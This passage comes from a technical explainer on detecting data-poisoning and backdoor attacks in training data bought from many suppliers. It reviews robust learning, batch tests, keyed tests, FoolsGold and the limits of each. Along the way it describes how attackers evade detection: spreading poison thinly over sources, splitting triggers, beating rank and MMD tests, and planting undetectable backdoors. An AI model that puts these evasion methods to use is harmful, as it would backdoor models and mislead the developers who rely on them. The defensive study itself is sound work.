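If the attacker controls half of the sources or more, the learner can't tell which sources are honest by comparing them, because the attacker can invent a false distribution and send batches consistent with it. Qiao and Valiant mention two solutions from earlier research. The learner can produce a short list of possible answers, at least one of which is close to the truth, or it can use a small amount of verified data.

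*Batch List-Decodable Linear Regression via Higher Moments* (2025) follows the first approach for *linear regression*, which predicts a number from a weighted sum of other numbers. Its method allows for most batches being unreliable and produces a list of candidate models. The developer still has to choose one, which will usually require some trusted data.

Konstantinov and Lampert (2019), in *Robust Learning from Untrusted Sources*, start with a small reference set of trusted data. They compare each source with this set and give the source a weight between 0 and 1, so a doubtful source can still contribute a little. They measure the *discrepancy* between the two datasets, which is the largest difference in error rate between them for any model of the chosen type. If some model classifies 90% of the reference set correctly but only 60% of the source, the discrepancy is at least 0.3.

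To estimate the discrepancy for a task with two classes, Konstantinov and Lampert reverse all the labels in one of the datasets and train a model on both together. A model that does well on this combined data is good on one of the original datasets and bad on the other. The weights w are then the ones that minimise:

Σ wᵢdᵢ + λ √(Σ wᵢ² / nᵢ)

Here dᵢ is the discrepancy of source i, nᵢ is its number of examples, and the weights add up to 1. The first term favours sources that resemble the reference set. The second favours spreading the weight over many examples, which reduces the effect of chance. λ controls the balance between them, and the developer chooses the value that works best on the reference set.

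Suppose two sources have 1,000 examples each, with discrepancies of 0.05 and 0.25, and λ is 10. The formula gives the first source 75% of the weight and the second 25%. If the second source's discrepancy were 0.45, its weight would be zero.

In one experiment, the task was to classify Amazon reviews as positive or negative. For each of 957 products, the developer had 100 trusted reviews of that product and 100 reviews of every other product. The weighted method had an average error rate of 28.9%, compared with 30.1% for training on the trusted reviews alone and 31.2% for training on everything. The gain is small, and the other reviews were less relevant rather than malicious.

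In a second experiment, Konstantinov and Lampert divided photographs of animals into a reference set and 59 sources of 500 pictures each, then deliberately damaged some of the sources. They used six kinds of damage, such as blurring the pictures or shuffling the labels, and 85 tasks, such as deciding whether the animal was black. The table shows in how many of the 510 combinations the weighted method was significantly better than each alternative. The weighted method was never significantly worse than either.

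| Damaged sources (of 59) | Better than using all data | Better than using only the reference set |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 115 | 505 |
| 30 | 370 | 487 |
| 50 | 468 | 442 |
| 55 | 479 | 325 |
| 59 | 484 | 0 |

The method could still use the four undamaged sources when 55 of the 59 were damaged. When all 59 were damaged, it did about as well as using the reference set alone, which is the best possible result in that case. Methods based on medians failed once more than half the sources were damaged.

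None of the six kinds of damage was a backdoor, and a backdoor would be much harder to detect this way. If 2% of a delivery is poisoned, the poisoned examples can change any model's error rate by at most two percentage points, and therefore the discrepancy by at most 0.02. With 100 reference examples and an error rate of about 30%, chance typically moves a single model's measured error rate by 4.6 percentage points. The source with the 200 "Good luck!" pairs would therefore keep roughly its normal weight.

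### What the developer loses by merging sources

Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues (2020), in *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning*, showed that a developer doesn't always need the reference set. If fewer than half of the sources are corrupt and the honest ones share one distribution, the developer can train a model whose error approaches the best possible as each source provides more examples. This holds for a broad range of model types, and even if the attacker inspects all the data before choosing which sources to corrupt.

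The method measures the discrepancy between every pair of sources. It keeps each source that is close to at least half of the others, and trains on all the kept sources together. A corrupt source is kept only if it is close to at least one honest source, which limits the harm from training on it. If the honest sources are large enough, they are close to one another, so they are all kept.

Ignoring constants and logarithms, the extra error with N sources of n examples each is:

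1/√((1 − β)Nn) + β/√n

With 100 sources of 10,000 examples and β = 0.1, this is about 0.002. A single source known to be honest would give 1/√n, or 0.01. An honest participant can therefore gain from sharing data with others even if some of them are malicious.

Konstantinov and colleagues also proved two negative results. The first applies to a developer who merges all the sources and trains on them as one dataset. For any training method of this kind, there is a task on which a perfect model exists but the attacker can cause an error rate above β / (8(1 − β)) with probability at least 5%. With β = 0.1, that error rate is about 1.4%, no matter how much data the developer collects. The attacker in this proof still controls only whole sources, so robust learning depends on knowing which source each example came from, and a developer who merges the deliveries and discards the supplier labels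 loses that information.

Second, more sources can't replace larger ones. Whatever method the developer uses, the attacker can sometimes cause an error above β/(8n), even with an unlimited number of sources. For β = 0.1 and n = 200, this bound is only about 0.006%, so it matters more in theory than in practice.

These results ignore how much computation is needed. To measure a discrepancy exactly, the developer has to find the model whose error differs most between two datasets. Konstantinov and Lampert could approximate this for simple linear models, but a large neural network would require a separate training run for each pair of sources, or 4,950 runs for 100 sources.

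### Training with and without each source

A more direct way to judge a source is to measure its effect on the finished model. Baracaldo, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Mitigating Poisoning Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, group the training data by its recorded origin, such as the sensor, user account or software version that produced it. For each group, they train one model with the group and one without it, and they remove the group if the model trained without it is more accurate on trusted data.

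The same principle underlies the early filter in NIST's survey, which tests whether a single example lowers accuracy. Baracaldo and colleagues argue that testing a whole group makes the effect of poison more obvious. It also requires fewer training runs, since a developer with one million examples from 100 suppliers would need about 100 comparisons instead of a million. Baracaldo and colleagues report that their method improved detection over a calibrated version of the filter. But in these experiments, each compromised device sent only poisoned examples, which is the easiest case for a method that tests whole groups.

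They also describe a version that needs no trusted data. It randomly splits every group's examples, using half for training and half for evaluation. When it tests a group, it removes that group's examples from both the training and evaluation data, so that a corrupt source can't influence its own evaluation.

Baracaldo's team generated 200 honest data points in two classes, with the true boundary at 0, and added 30 poisoned points from one source. The poison moved the model's boundary to 2.84, and removing it from the training half moved the boundary back to −0.20. But measured accuracy fell from 82% to 78%, because the evaluation half still contained poisoned points that now counted as errors. Once the team removed those too, accuracy rose to 93%, and the method correctly identified the source as poisoned.

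One weakness is that the method removes a group after any improvement in accuracy, however small. If each of 100 suppliers provides 1% of the data, removing an honest one may barely change accuracy, and chance could easily produce a small improvement. The developer could also remove random groups of the same size and check whether the supplier's effect is unusual by comparison. This is another permutation test, but it needs many more training runs, which may be practical when fine-tuning a small model but not when training a large one from scratch.

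The method also assumes the attacker wants to lower overall accuracy, which the "Good luck!" supplier does not. Baracaldo and colleagues note that a developer could use other measures of performance, but a measure can reveal a backdoor only if it includes inputs with the trigger. Comparing one group at a time can also fail when several sources send the same poison, because the model still learns the backdoor from the other sources.

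### How well the assumptions fit real suppliers

An honest majority is plausible for a developer who has contracts with 100 separate companies, although shared software, such as the library behind the Mercor breach, could give one intruder access to most of them. It is much less certain for a crowdsourcing platform or the open web, where one person can open hundreds of accounts. The theory counts sources rather than examples, so a supplier of 40% of the data counts the same as a supplier of 0.1%, unless the developer divides the larger supplier's data into smaller groups.

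The developer also has to choose the right groups. Suppose each of 100 suppliers employs 50 annotators, who write 200 pairs each, and one annotator at each supplier is corrupt. Every source is corrupt if the developer groups the data by supplier, so there is no guarantee, but grouping by annotator makes β 2% and the floor on the error for batches of 200 0.001. *Learning Structured Distributions From Untrusted Batches* (2020) also gives crowdsourcing as an application, with each user as a source. But suppliers don't always say who wrote what, and a corrupt supplier could invent the names, although Baracaldo and colleagues assume that records of origin can't be forged.

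Honest suppliers also differ, as the comparisons of their writing habits showed, and this may be the most damaging problem for the theory. If one supplier ends 3% of its answers with "Good luck!" and the target rate is 2%, η is at least 0.02 for that feature alone. With β = 0.1 and 10,000 examples per batch, the attacker's part of the floor is only 0.0007, so the part due to ordinary differences is almost 30 times as large. *On the Gradient Heterogeneity Dynamics of Adversarially Robust Federated Regression* (2026) allows every honest participant to have a different distribution, but still assumes that fewer than half of the participants are malicious. Konstantinov and colleagues note that different distributions make the problem much harder, and cite earlier work showing that an attacker can then make any chosen bad outcome more likely, by an amount at least proportional to the share of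 sources the attacker controls.

Even if all these assumptions hold, the guarantees limit only average error, which a backdoor may hardly change. An L1 error of 0.005, the floor for β = 0.1 and n = 200, corresponds to moving 0.25% of the probability from some values to others. In a dataset of one million examples, that is 2,500, ten times the number of documents that Souly and colleagues needed for their "sudo" backdoor. The comparison is rough, because the floor describes the worst case, in which a value appears about half the time. Honest batches vary much less in how often they contain something rare, so a method designed for rare combinations could set a tighter limit.

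The guarantees for classifiers limit the average error on honest inputs. No such limit, however small, can rule out a backdoor whose trigger never appears in honest inputs, because the model can give the attacker's answer every time the trigger appears without raising that average.

A developer could apply the same theory to a narrower question, such as how answers about "sudo" end. If one honest question in 1,000 mentions "sudo", a delivery of 10,000 pairs contains about ten such questions. With n = 10 and β = 0.1, the floor is about 0.022, so a good method might estimate the share of these answers that end with "Good luck!" to within a few percentage points of the honest rate. Deliveries that raise this share would then stand out, but only if the developer had thought to look at questions about "sudo".

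## Can an attacker who knows the test pass it?

A supplier who knows which feature a buyer measures can often choose poison that leaves the result unchanged. *Keyed Non-Parametric Hypothesis Tests Protecting Machine Learning From Poisoning Attacks* (Cheng, Chu and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with the Mann-Whitney test, a standard rank test. The reference set was a million values drawn from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 3. The batch was a million values, each randomly set to −15 or 15. The two sets barely overlap, yet the test gave a p-value of 0.99, which is no evidence of a difference.

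### Why the rank test fails

The Mann-Whitney test measures only whether one set tends to rank higher than the other. Suppose the reference scores are 4, 5, 6 and 7, and the batch scores are 1, 2, 9 and 10. When all eight are sorted together, the batch takes positions 1, 2, 7 and 8, and the reference set takes positions 3 to 6. Both sets have an average position of 4.5, so the test finds no difference. In Cheng's example, about half of the batch ranks below nearly every reference value and the other half ranks above, so the average positions again match.

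An attacker who chooses at random between −15 and 15 would raise an alarm about 11% of the time at a 5% threshold, because one value can come up often enough to make the batch rank too high or too low. Using exactly half a million of each would avoid that risk.

A buyer could add a check on the spread of the scores, which would catch this batch. The attacker could then switch to scores of −3 and 3, which have the same average and standard deviation as the reference values and still pass the rank test. Each new check adds a condition the attacker must meet, but an attacker who knows all the checks can plan for them together.

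### Keeping part of the test secret

Cryptographers usually assume that an attacker knows everything about a system except a secret key. Cheng and colleagues apply this principle to batch tests. The key in their *keyed test* is a set of random polynomials (formulas such as x⁴ − x² + x). The buyer chooses new polynomials before each test, applies a secret polynomial to every score in both sets, and then runs the rank test on the results.

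Squaring the scores before ranking them exposes a batch made up only of −15s and 15s. Every score becomes 225, which is higher than nearly every squared reference value, so the whole batch moves to the top of the list. An attacker who expected squaring could make a quarter of the values −15, a quarter 15 and the rest 0, which would pass the rank test both before and after squaring. The attacker would find it much harder to prepare for a formula chosen after the delivery arrives.

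A single polynomial may miss the difference, so the buyer uses several and combines their p-values with *Stouffer's method*. This converts each p-value into a z, the number of standard errors that would give that p-value, and calculates:

Z = (z₁ + z₂ + … + z_k) / √k

If nine tests each give a p-value of 0.2, each z is 0.84 and Z is 2.5, which gives a combined p-value of about 0.006. The formula assumes that the tests are independent, but these nine use the same scores. If all nine polynomials put the scores in the same order, the buyer would be counting one test nine times, and the correct p-value would still be 0.2. The buyer can correct for this by recalculating Z for each random division in a permutation test.

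In Cheng's simulations, the reference values came from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Every value in a poisoned batch was −q or q, with q set to 3, 2, 1 or 0.5. Each set had 50 values, and the researchers applied nine random polynomials of degree 4. They ran 1,000 simulations for each setting, then repeated them with honest batches. The combined p-values stayed close to zero for poisoned batches, and the method didn't noticeably affect honest ones. The results are shown as graphs, without the test's power at a fixed false alarm rate.

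The method can also fail when the poisoned values are very far from the honest ones, because the highest power in the polynomial then determines the order of the values. If that power is odd, as in x³, the extreme negative values stay at the bottom and the extreme positive values stay at the top, so the rank test fails as before. If it is even, both groups move to the same end and the test catches every batch. The buyer therefore has to choose the polynomials carefully.

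The simulations also used very few possible keys because, for simplicity, every coefficient was −1, 0 or 1. Adding a constant to a polynomial or reversing all its signs doesn't change the result of a two-sided rank test, so there were only 39 different tests. An attacker could check a planned batch against all of them. Coefficients with many decimal places would prevent this.

More seriously, a keyed test misses anything the score doesn't measure, whichever polynomial the buyer uses, just as an ordinary rank test does. The buyer would do better to keep the feature itself secret, for example by testing random combinations of the numbers in an embedding. Cheng's group didn't test this.

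The group also used artificial numbers, not training data, and its poisoned batches contained no honest values. A delivery with 2% poison would give a much weaker signal than these did. The researchers warn that an attacker who can alternate between supplying data and observing the model may learn which batches the test accepts. A commercial supplier can learn this more easily, because it sees whether the buyer pays for a delivery or rejects it.

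Repeated attempts help the attacker even if the key changes each time. If the test catches 90% of poisoned deliveries, a supplier who can send ten new ones has a 65% chance of getting at least one through. To prevent this, the buyer can count earlier rejections against the supplier and avoid explaining which check failed.

### Attacks on tests that measure many features

An informed attacker may still fool MMD and classifier tests, even though they compare many features at once. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Attack and Defense for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests*, attacked six tests, including two versions of MMD and two classifier tests. Their attacker starts with two sets that differ, such as pictures of cats and dogs, and is allowed to change each pixel in one set by a small amount. For MMD, the attacker adjusts the pixels step by step to reduce MMD² divided by its standard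 deviation, the same ratio that Gao and colleagues maximised to tune their test. In one example, the tests could tell cats from dogs before the attack but not afterwards.

Using several tests together sometimes stopped an attack designed for one of them, but almost always failed against an attack that reduced a weighted sum of all the tests' measures. Xu and colleagues had more success training the kernel on pictures already altered by such an attack, which they report made the test significantly more robust.

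They also proved that the guaranteed minimum power of an MMD test falls as the attacker is allowed to make larger changes. An attack could therefore succeed, but the proof doesn't show that one will. The group didn't train models on the altered pictures, so the experiments don't show whether poison would still work after such changes.

### Must effective poisoning be detectable?

If poisoned deliveries followed the same distribution as honest ones, no test could detect them, but they would also have no special effect on the model. Suppose a backdoor appears in 95% of models trained on poisoned deliveries and in 1% of models trained on honest ones. Training a model on a delivery and checking for the backdoor is then itself a batch test, with a power of 95% and a false alarm rate of 1%. Any poison that reliably changes the model must therefore make the deliveries statistically different from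 honest ones. However, the buyer can run this test only if they know the trigger, and the argument doesn't provide a test that works without it.

*Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* formalizes the claim using its Conformal Separability Test. The buyer trains one model on data known to be clean and another on the suspect data, then gives both the same input. For each model, the buyer calculates a p-value for every possible label, which is low if the label fits the input unusually badly according to that model. The labels with p-values above a threshold ε form the model's *prediction set*. The test flags the input if the two sets have no label in common.

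Suppose a picture of a military jet contains a trigger that makes the poisoned model answer "airliner". The clean model might give "jet" a p-value of 0.6 and "airliner" 0.02, while the poisoned model gives "jet" 0.01 and "airliner" 0.7. At a threshold of 0.05, the clean model's set contains only "jet" and the poisoned model's set contains only "airliner", so the test flags the picture.

The paper counts an attack on an input as effective at threshold r if it meets these conditions:

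- The clean model gives the attacker's label a p-value below r, and lower than that of the correct label.
- The poisoned model gives the attacker's label a p-value above r, and every other label r or less.

The sets then can't overlap, because the clean model's set excludes the attacker's label and the poisoned model's set contains nothing else.

The paper then shows that this would be rare with honest data, assuming that the examples are *exchangeable*, meaning every order is equally likely. Each prediction set then contains the correct label with probability at least 1 − ε. If the two datasets are also independent, the sets fail to overlap with probability at most 1 − (1 − ε)², or 9.75% when ε is 0.05. Effective poisoning makes the sets fail to overlap much more often, so by the theorem the two datasets are statistically separable, even if the attacker has unlimited computing power.

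The independence assumption can't strictly hold, because the proof adds the same random test input to both datasets. This matters little, since a simpler argument that doesn't assume independence gives almost the same limit. If each set misses the correct label at most 5% of the time, the chance that at least one of them misses it is at most 10%.

The definition of "effective" is a bigger weakness, because it assumes most of the conclusion. The theorem doesn't cover an attack that makes the model prefer the attacker's label but leaves the correct label plausible, because such an attack doesn't count as effective. The theory also applies only to models that choose from a fixed list of labels, which excludes models that write free text. Two honest suppliers who label ambiguous pictures differently could also produce prediction sets that don't overlap.

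### What the test needs to know

In the main experiment on CIFAR-10, the attacker placed a small patch on some of the training pictures and changed their labels. The paper's four researchers then tested 500 new pictures with the patch and 500 without it. These are the results at a threshold of 0.05:

| Poisoned share of training data | Attack success | Pictures with the patch missed | Clean pictures flagged |
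|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002% | 69% | 48.0% | 0.4% |
| 0.01% | 98% | 6.4% | 0.0% |
| 0.1% | 99.8% | 2.4% | 0.8% |
| 1% | 100% | 1.4% | 1.6% |

The test missed fewer pictures as the attack became more effective, which supports the main idea. But at the lowest poisoning rate, 0.01% of the traffic-sign data, the attack succeeded 88% of the time and the test missed 27.5% of the pictures with the patch. Some pictures must therefore have both fooled the model and escaped the test.

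The researchers also tried Witches' Brew, an attack that slightly alters some training pictures so that the model misclassifies one chosen picture, which the attacker leaves unchanged. They trained 100 pairs of clean and poisoned models, with 1.1% of the training data poisoned. The attack succeeded 35% of the time, and the test had a 9% miss rate and a 3% false alarm rate.

A buyer who doesn't know the trigger would learn much less from this test. That buyer would be testing ordinary pictures, which don't contain the patch, and the last column of the table shows those results. With 0.01% poison, the attack worked almost every time, but the test flagged none of the ordinary pictures. For Witches' Brew, the buyer would similarly need to include the attacker's chosen picture among the test inputs.

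The buyer also needs clean training data, and the paper gives no minimum amount. In the patch experiments, the suspect dataset was a copy of the clean one with some pictures altered, so comparing the files would have revealed the changes. The paper is mainly about protecting a dataset that was once clean, which is easier than checking new data from a supplier.

The paper also leaves open whether an attacker could make each poisoned example follow the same distribution as an honest one. Even then, the examples could be unusual in their order or frequency. This is consistent with the argument above, which requires the delivery as a whole to differ but not any individual example.

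### Finding the difference

Even when a difference must exist, the buyer needs enough data to distinguish it from chance and enough computing power to find it. Suppose the trigger is a combination of words from a vocabulary of 10,000. There are about 50 million possible pairs and 400 trillion possible sets of four. With the Bonferroni correction and a 5% overall false alarm rate, the threshold for z is about 6.0 for pairs and 8.2 for sets of four. Testing sets of four therefore takes less than twice as many examples as testing pairs for the same statistical power. But a document with 500 different words contains about 125,000 pairs and 2.6 billion sets of four, so counting the sets of four takes about 20,000 times as much computation. A trigger could also be a writing style or sentence structure, which word counts might miss.

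Cryptography suggests a way to make the search infeasible. It provides rules that are easy to apply with a secret key but infeasible to learn from examples without it. If an attacker could use such a rule to decide which inputs trigger a backdoor, a defender without the key could not reconstruct the rule in practice.

Kaneko (2026) proves in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker can't use a secret rule that the model can learn but a defender can't, if the rule affects training only through the labels of the poisoned examples. The training program is itself a method for learning the rule from those examples. If no feasible method can learn the rule, the model can't learn it either, and the attack fails. If the model does learn it, a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the rule equally well.

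Kaneko also tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using two kinds of secret key. When the key was a single position in the input, the attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the rule rose together. When finding the key required solving a hard cryptographic problem, both stayed at chance.

This result on poisoned data is about reconstructing a trigger rule, not detecting that one exists. The defender needs examples labeled by whether each input is a trigger. A buyer has all of the poisoned examples in a delivery but doesn't know which ones they are. The proof also doesn't cover attackers who tailor the training inputs to the secret rule or interfere with the training program.

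*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) shows how an attacker who controls training can hide a backdoor using digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can create. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who can only give the model inputs and observe its outputs can't feasibly detect the backdoor. For certain simple types of model, the paper also constructs a backdoor that stays hidden from someone who can inspect the model's parameters and training data. To plant it, the attacker uses the agreed data and algorithm and tampers only with the random numbers used in training. A batch test couldn't detect either backdoor, because both are planted in the model and the training data is clean.

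*Data-Driven Control from Poisoned Data* (2026) studies systems that learn to control a machine from recorded measurements, where an attacker can change the unprotected records in any way. It proves that no method can guarantee detection from the poisoned records alone, even if the defender knows the maximum number of corrupted measurement channels. The defender needs a further assumption, such as a long enough period without an attack. A reference set plays a similar role for a buyer of training data.

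### The trade-off between stealth and effect

An attacker can make poison harder to detect by using less of it, but this usually weakens the attack. *Pick your Poison* (Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023) measured this trade-off for image classifiers. It tested the trained models rather than the data, using a detector that searches for a pattern that fools the suspect model but not a repaired copy. It measured detection with the *AUC*, the probability that the detector rates a random poisoned model as more suspicious than a random clean one. An AUC of 0.5 means the detector does no better than guessing. The table shows results for attacks triggered by a small patch. ImageNet has 1.23 million photographs, and CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training pictures.

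| Training data | Poisoned pictures | Attack success | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 69% | 0.56 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 99% | 0.80 |
| CIFAR-10, correct labels | 750 | 60% | 0.81 |
| ImageNet | 100 | 3% | 0.57 |
| ImageNet | 4,000 | 93% | 0.96 |

On ImageNet, the attack was either weak or easy to detect. On CIFAR-10, five pictures were enough for a fairly effective attack, and the detector could barely distinguish the poisoned model from a clean one. At a similar success rate, an attacker who kept the correct labels needed many more pictures and was easier to detect (third row).

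The detector worked far better than a simple test on the data could have. With d = 1, 20 poisoned pictures among 50,000 give a z of only 0.09, but the detector could often recognise the resulting models. Training had turned a few scattered examples into a behaviour that the detector could test for directly.

Lukas and Kerschbaum also tested whether backdoors survived repair, meaning further training on a small set of trusted pictures. They allowed repair to reduce the model's accuracy by at most two percentage points. When the trusted set was 1% the size of the training data, repair reduced the success rates of all six standard attacks on CIFAR-10 to 5% or less. They then designed an attack that splits the trigger into eight pieces and shows only one in each poisoned picture. This attack still succeeded at least 35% of the time after repair, but it was easy to detect. An attacker who controlled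 the model's parameters did better, with a success rate of at least 75% after repair and a detection AUC of at most 0.66.

No data poisoning attack in these experiments was both hard to detect and hard to remove, but this doesn't prove that no such attack exists, since the experiments covered only particular attacks and defences. One attack on ImageNet succeeded 46% of the time and was detected with an AUC of only 0.55, although repair removed most of its effect. The ImageNet experiments started from clean pretrained models, so the results might differ for models poisoned from the start of training.

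An attacker who wants a backdoor to survive repair has a reason to plant more poisoned pictures, which can make the poisoning easier for a buyer to detect by testing the data. On CIFAR-10, removing a backdoor lowered accuracy by about one percentage point when it was planted with ten pictures and by nearly two when it was planted with 2,000. With d = 1, going from ten pictures to 2,000 also raises z for the training data from 0.04 to 8.9.

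## What happens when the poison is spread over many sources?

An attacker who controls many sources can put so little poison in each one that a test on a single delivery has almost no chance of detecting it. Suppose 1,000 sources each deliver 1,000 examples, and one example in each delivery is poisoned and scores one standard deviation above normal. By the power formula, each delivery has a z of about 0.03, but a reliable test needs 4.4.

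Combining the 1,000 values of z with Stouffer's method gives a combined z of 1, the same as testing the whole pool. With a false alarm rate of 0.1%, this test would detect the poison about 2% of the time. The combined z grows with the square root of the number of sources, so reaching 4.4 would take about 19,000 sources like these, or 19 million examples.

In practice the developer would need even more. Measuring the clean average precisely enough takes tens of millions of trusted examples. If the averages of honest sources also vary by 0.05 standard deviations, the number of sources needed rises to about 67,000. The guarantees for wholly corrupt sources assume that most sources are honest, so they don't apply when every source contains some poison.

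### Looking for what the examples share

The attacker chose the examples to produce one effect, so they probably have something in common, which an average does not take into account. Suppose one honest question in 1,000 contains "sudo" and one honest answer in fifty ends with "Good luck!". A pool of one million honest pairs would contain about 20 with both. If each of 1,000 suppliers adds one more such pair, the pool contains about 1,020. No single supplier looks suspicious, because about 2% of honest deliveries contain such a pair by chance. But the total is far too high to be an accident.

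The developer can find this without knowing the trigger, by counting every combination of a word and an ending. The search takes much more computation if the trigger combines several words. Supplier labels are still useful, because a phrase that one supplier uses 1,000 times may be a house style, while a rare combination that appears once in each of 1,000 deliveries is harder to explain.

Near-duplicates are another sign of coordination. One million examples form about 500 billion pairs. If one in a billion pairs of unrelated honest examples closely matches, about 500 pairs will match by chance. A thousand nearly identical poisoned examples would add 499,500 matches. The number of added matches grows with the square of the number of poisoned examples, so the test weakens quickly as the attacker uses fewer. The attacker can also reword each example to avoid a match. The developer could then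 compare embeddings instead of exact words, but this looser test would also match more honest examples.

### FoolsGold

Poisoned examples may have similar effects on the model even when they are worded differently. The best-known defence based on this idea comes from *federated learning*, which trains one model on data that stays on many separate devices, or clients. Each client trains the current model on its own data and sends the resulting changes, called an update, to a central server. The server averages the updates and sends back the improved model. The server never receives the data, so it can't check for repeated phrases.

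*Mitigating Sybils in Federated Learning Poisoning* (Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh, 2018) shows how easily fake clients can corrupt a shared model. Ten honest clients each held pictures of a different handwritten digit. Adding one malicious client with pictures of 1s labelled as 7s caused the model to classify 36% of 1s as 7s, and adding a second such client raised the figure to 96%.

The FoolsGold defence assumes that fake clients with a common goal send more similar updates than honest clients do. The server adds up all of each client's updates, which smooths out random variation between training steps, and calculates the cosine similarity between every pair of totals. Each client's weight is 1 minus its highest similarity to any other client. The server then rescales the weights so that the largest is 1, and a final formula pushes high weights up to 1 and low weights down to 0.

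Suppose two fake clients have a similarity of 0.95 to each other. An honest client that holds the real 1s has a similarity of 0.6 to both, and a second honest client has a similarity of 0.1 to everyone. The fake clients get zero weight, but without a correction the first honest client would keep only 28% of its weight because it resembles them. FoolsGold "pardons" clients whose highest similarity is lower than that of the clients they resemble. It multiplies the 0.6 by 0.6/0.95, which gives 0.38, and the honest client then keeps its full weight.

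The FoolsGold defense stopped an attack by 990 fake clients against ten honest ones. It doesn't need an honest majority, though each class must appear in at least one honest client's data. Multi-Krum, an older method that discards the updates furthest from the rest, failed once more than a third of the clients were fake. Fung and colleagues also tested FoolsGold with five fake clients and ten honest ones, varying how much the clients' data overlapped, and the attack succeeded at most about 1% of the time.

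FoolsGold did worst against a single attacker, because a lone attacker has no accomplice to resemble. In one such test, on network traffic records, it wrongly penalised an honest client for colluding with the attacker.

Attackers who know the method can also make their updates look different. One fake client can add random noise to its update while another subtracts the same noise, so the noise cancels out when the server adds the updates. This attack worked when FoolsGold compared all of the model's parameters, but failed when it compared only the most important 10% or fewer. Attackers can also wait to send poison until their fake clients' updates are sufficiently different. With a very strict limit on similarity, that attack needed at least ten fake clients for every honest client with opposing data. An attacker who can create accounts freely may be able to create that many.

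*The Limitations of Federated Learning in Sybil Settings*, the later version of Fung, Yoon and Beschastnikh's work, distinguishes fake clients that train on identical data from those that train on different data or invent their updates. It presents FoolsGold as a defence against the first kind when they share a specific goal.

Other researchers found that FoolsGold can fail badly. *FLAME* (2021) tested it against a backdoor attack on three tasks: predicting words in Reddit posts, classifying CIFAR-10 photographs and detecting intrusions in traffic from household devices.

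| Task | Backdoor success, no defence | Backdoor success, FoolsGold | Normal accuracy, no defence | Normal accuracy, FoolsGold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 100% | 0% | 22.6% | 22.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 81.9% | 100% | 89.8% | 52.3% |
| Device traffic | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.2% |

*FLAME* attributes the success on Reddit to large differences between honest users' data. On CIFAR-10, each client had a random set of pictures, so honest clients resembled one another. A defence that removes many honest updates and too few poisoned ones increases the attacker's share of what remains, which can make the attack stronger than with no defence. Fung's group had reported good results even when honest clients had similar data, but it used different attacks, so the method's success probably depends on the attack as well as the data.

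Methods that discard unusual updates have nearly the opposite problem. *FedGuard* (2025) notes that they become much less effective when data differ greatly between honest clients or many clients are malicious. A developer therefore needs to know how much honest sources normally differ before choosing either approach.

*Towards Sybil Resilience in Decentralized Learning* (2023) points out that FoolsGold also requires a lot of computation when there are many clients, because it compares every pair. Keeping a history of each client's updates is also difficult when the clients are phones. *Decoding FL Defenses* (2025) explains that defences that rely on a consistent history don't suit this setting, since the server doesn't select every client in every round.

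A developer who buys data could adapt the method by calculating the average gradient of each supplier's delivery and comparing the directions. This might work for suppliers who send mostly poison, but not for the 1,000 sources with one poisoned example each. If the developer first subtracts the average gradient of trusted data, and the examples' remaining gradients are about the same size, the poison raises the similarity between two deliveries by only about 0.001. Fung's group found that fake clients' updates were still distinctive when 10% of those clients' data was poisoned, but that is 100 times the share in these deliveries.

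### When honest sources copy one another

Honest sources are often similar for harmless reasons. Two suppliers may hire the same subcontractor, follow the same style guide or draft their answers with the same language model. Websites republish the same news stories, recipes and software manuals. If 40 honest suppliers each include one passage from the same manual, the pool contains 780 matching pairs. Under a test that assumes the suppliers are independent, that many matches would be practically impossible by chance, so the test would raise an alarm.

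The same problem appeared when Fung's group made FoolsGold compare only 1% of the model's parameters. With so little information, honest clients also seemed to collude, and the model's accuracy fell.

Past deliveries can show how much suppliers' data normally overlaps. The developer can also trace copied text to its origin and remove or group the copies before testing. The most suspicious remaining matches are those without an ordinary explanation, such as unrelated suppliers making the same strange addition to different texts. The developer should check what a match contains before penalising anyone, since a similarity score doesn't show who copied whom. An attacker could copy an honest supplier's public data so that an automatic rule like FoolsGold's would lower the weight of both.

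### Dividing an attack into parts

Sources that work together don't have to send similar things. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (Arif, Lou and Zheng, August 2026) demonstrated this with an attack on deployed models that changes neither the model nor its training data. The attack splits a hidden condition between two files that developers often download with a model. One is a wrapper, the program that prepares prompts and formats answers, and the other contains settings, known as metadata. Each file can look harmless when inspected alone, but when the two match, the wrapper alters the model's answers.

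Arif and colleagues tested the attack on fifteen language and vision-language models, using harmless effects such as adding a banner to each answer. The condition always triggered when both parts were present. On the five models in the main experiment, the altered output was visible or active in 91% to 100% of cases before any defence. This fell to between 68% and 80% with metadata scanning, wrapper scanning or PromptShield, which looks for suspicious content.

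The group also tried partial signing, in which a digital signature covers the model and other packages but not the two files that carry the attack. The attack's success rate fell to between 75% and 82%, which is odd because partial signing leaves those files unprotected. The group attributes values below 100% partly to how the tests displayed and read the answers. Some of the apparent benefit of the other defences may therefore also come from the measurements. Signing all the files, including the wrapper and metadata, blocks the attack if the signer is trustworthy and signed clean versions.

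The experiment doesn't show that the same division works in training data. The closest evidence is an attack by Lukas and Kerschbaum in which each poisoned picture contained only one of eight pieces of a trigger. An attacker could in principle send each piece through a different supplier, so that no delivery contained the whole trigger. The developer would then have to test the deliveries together, and a search for near-duplicates might still miss the connection between the pieces.

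### Comments on other people's websites

An attacker can spread poison over many sources on the open web without owning any of them. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, a study from July 2026, considers an attacker who uses automated tools to post comments on ordinary websites. The attacker doesn't know which pages a developer will collect or keep, so most of the comments will never reach a model.

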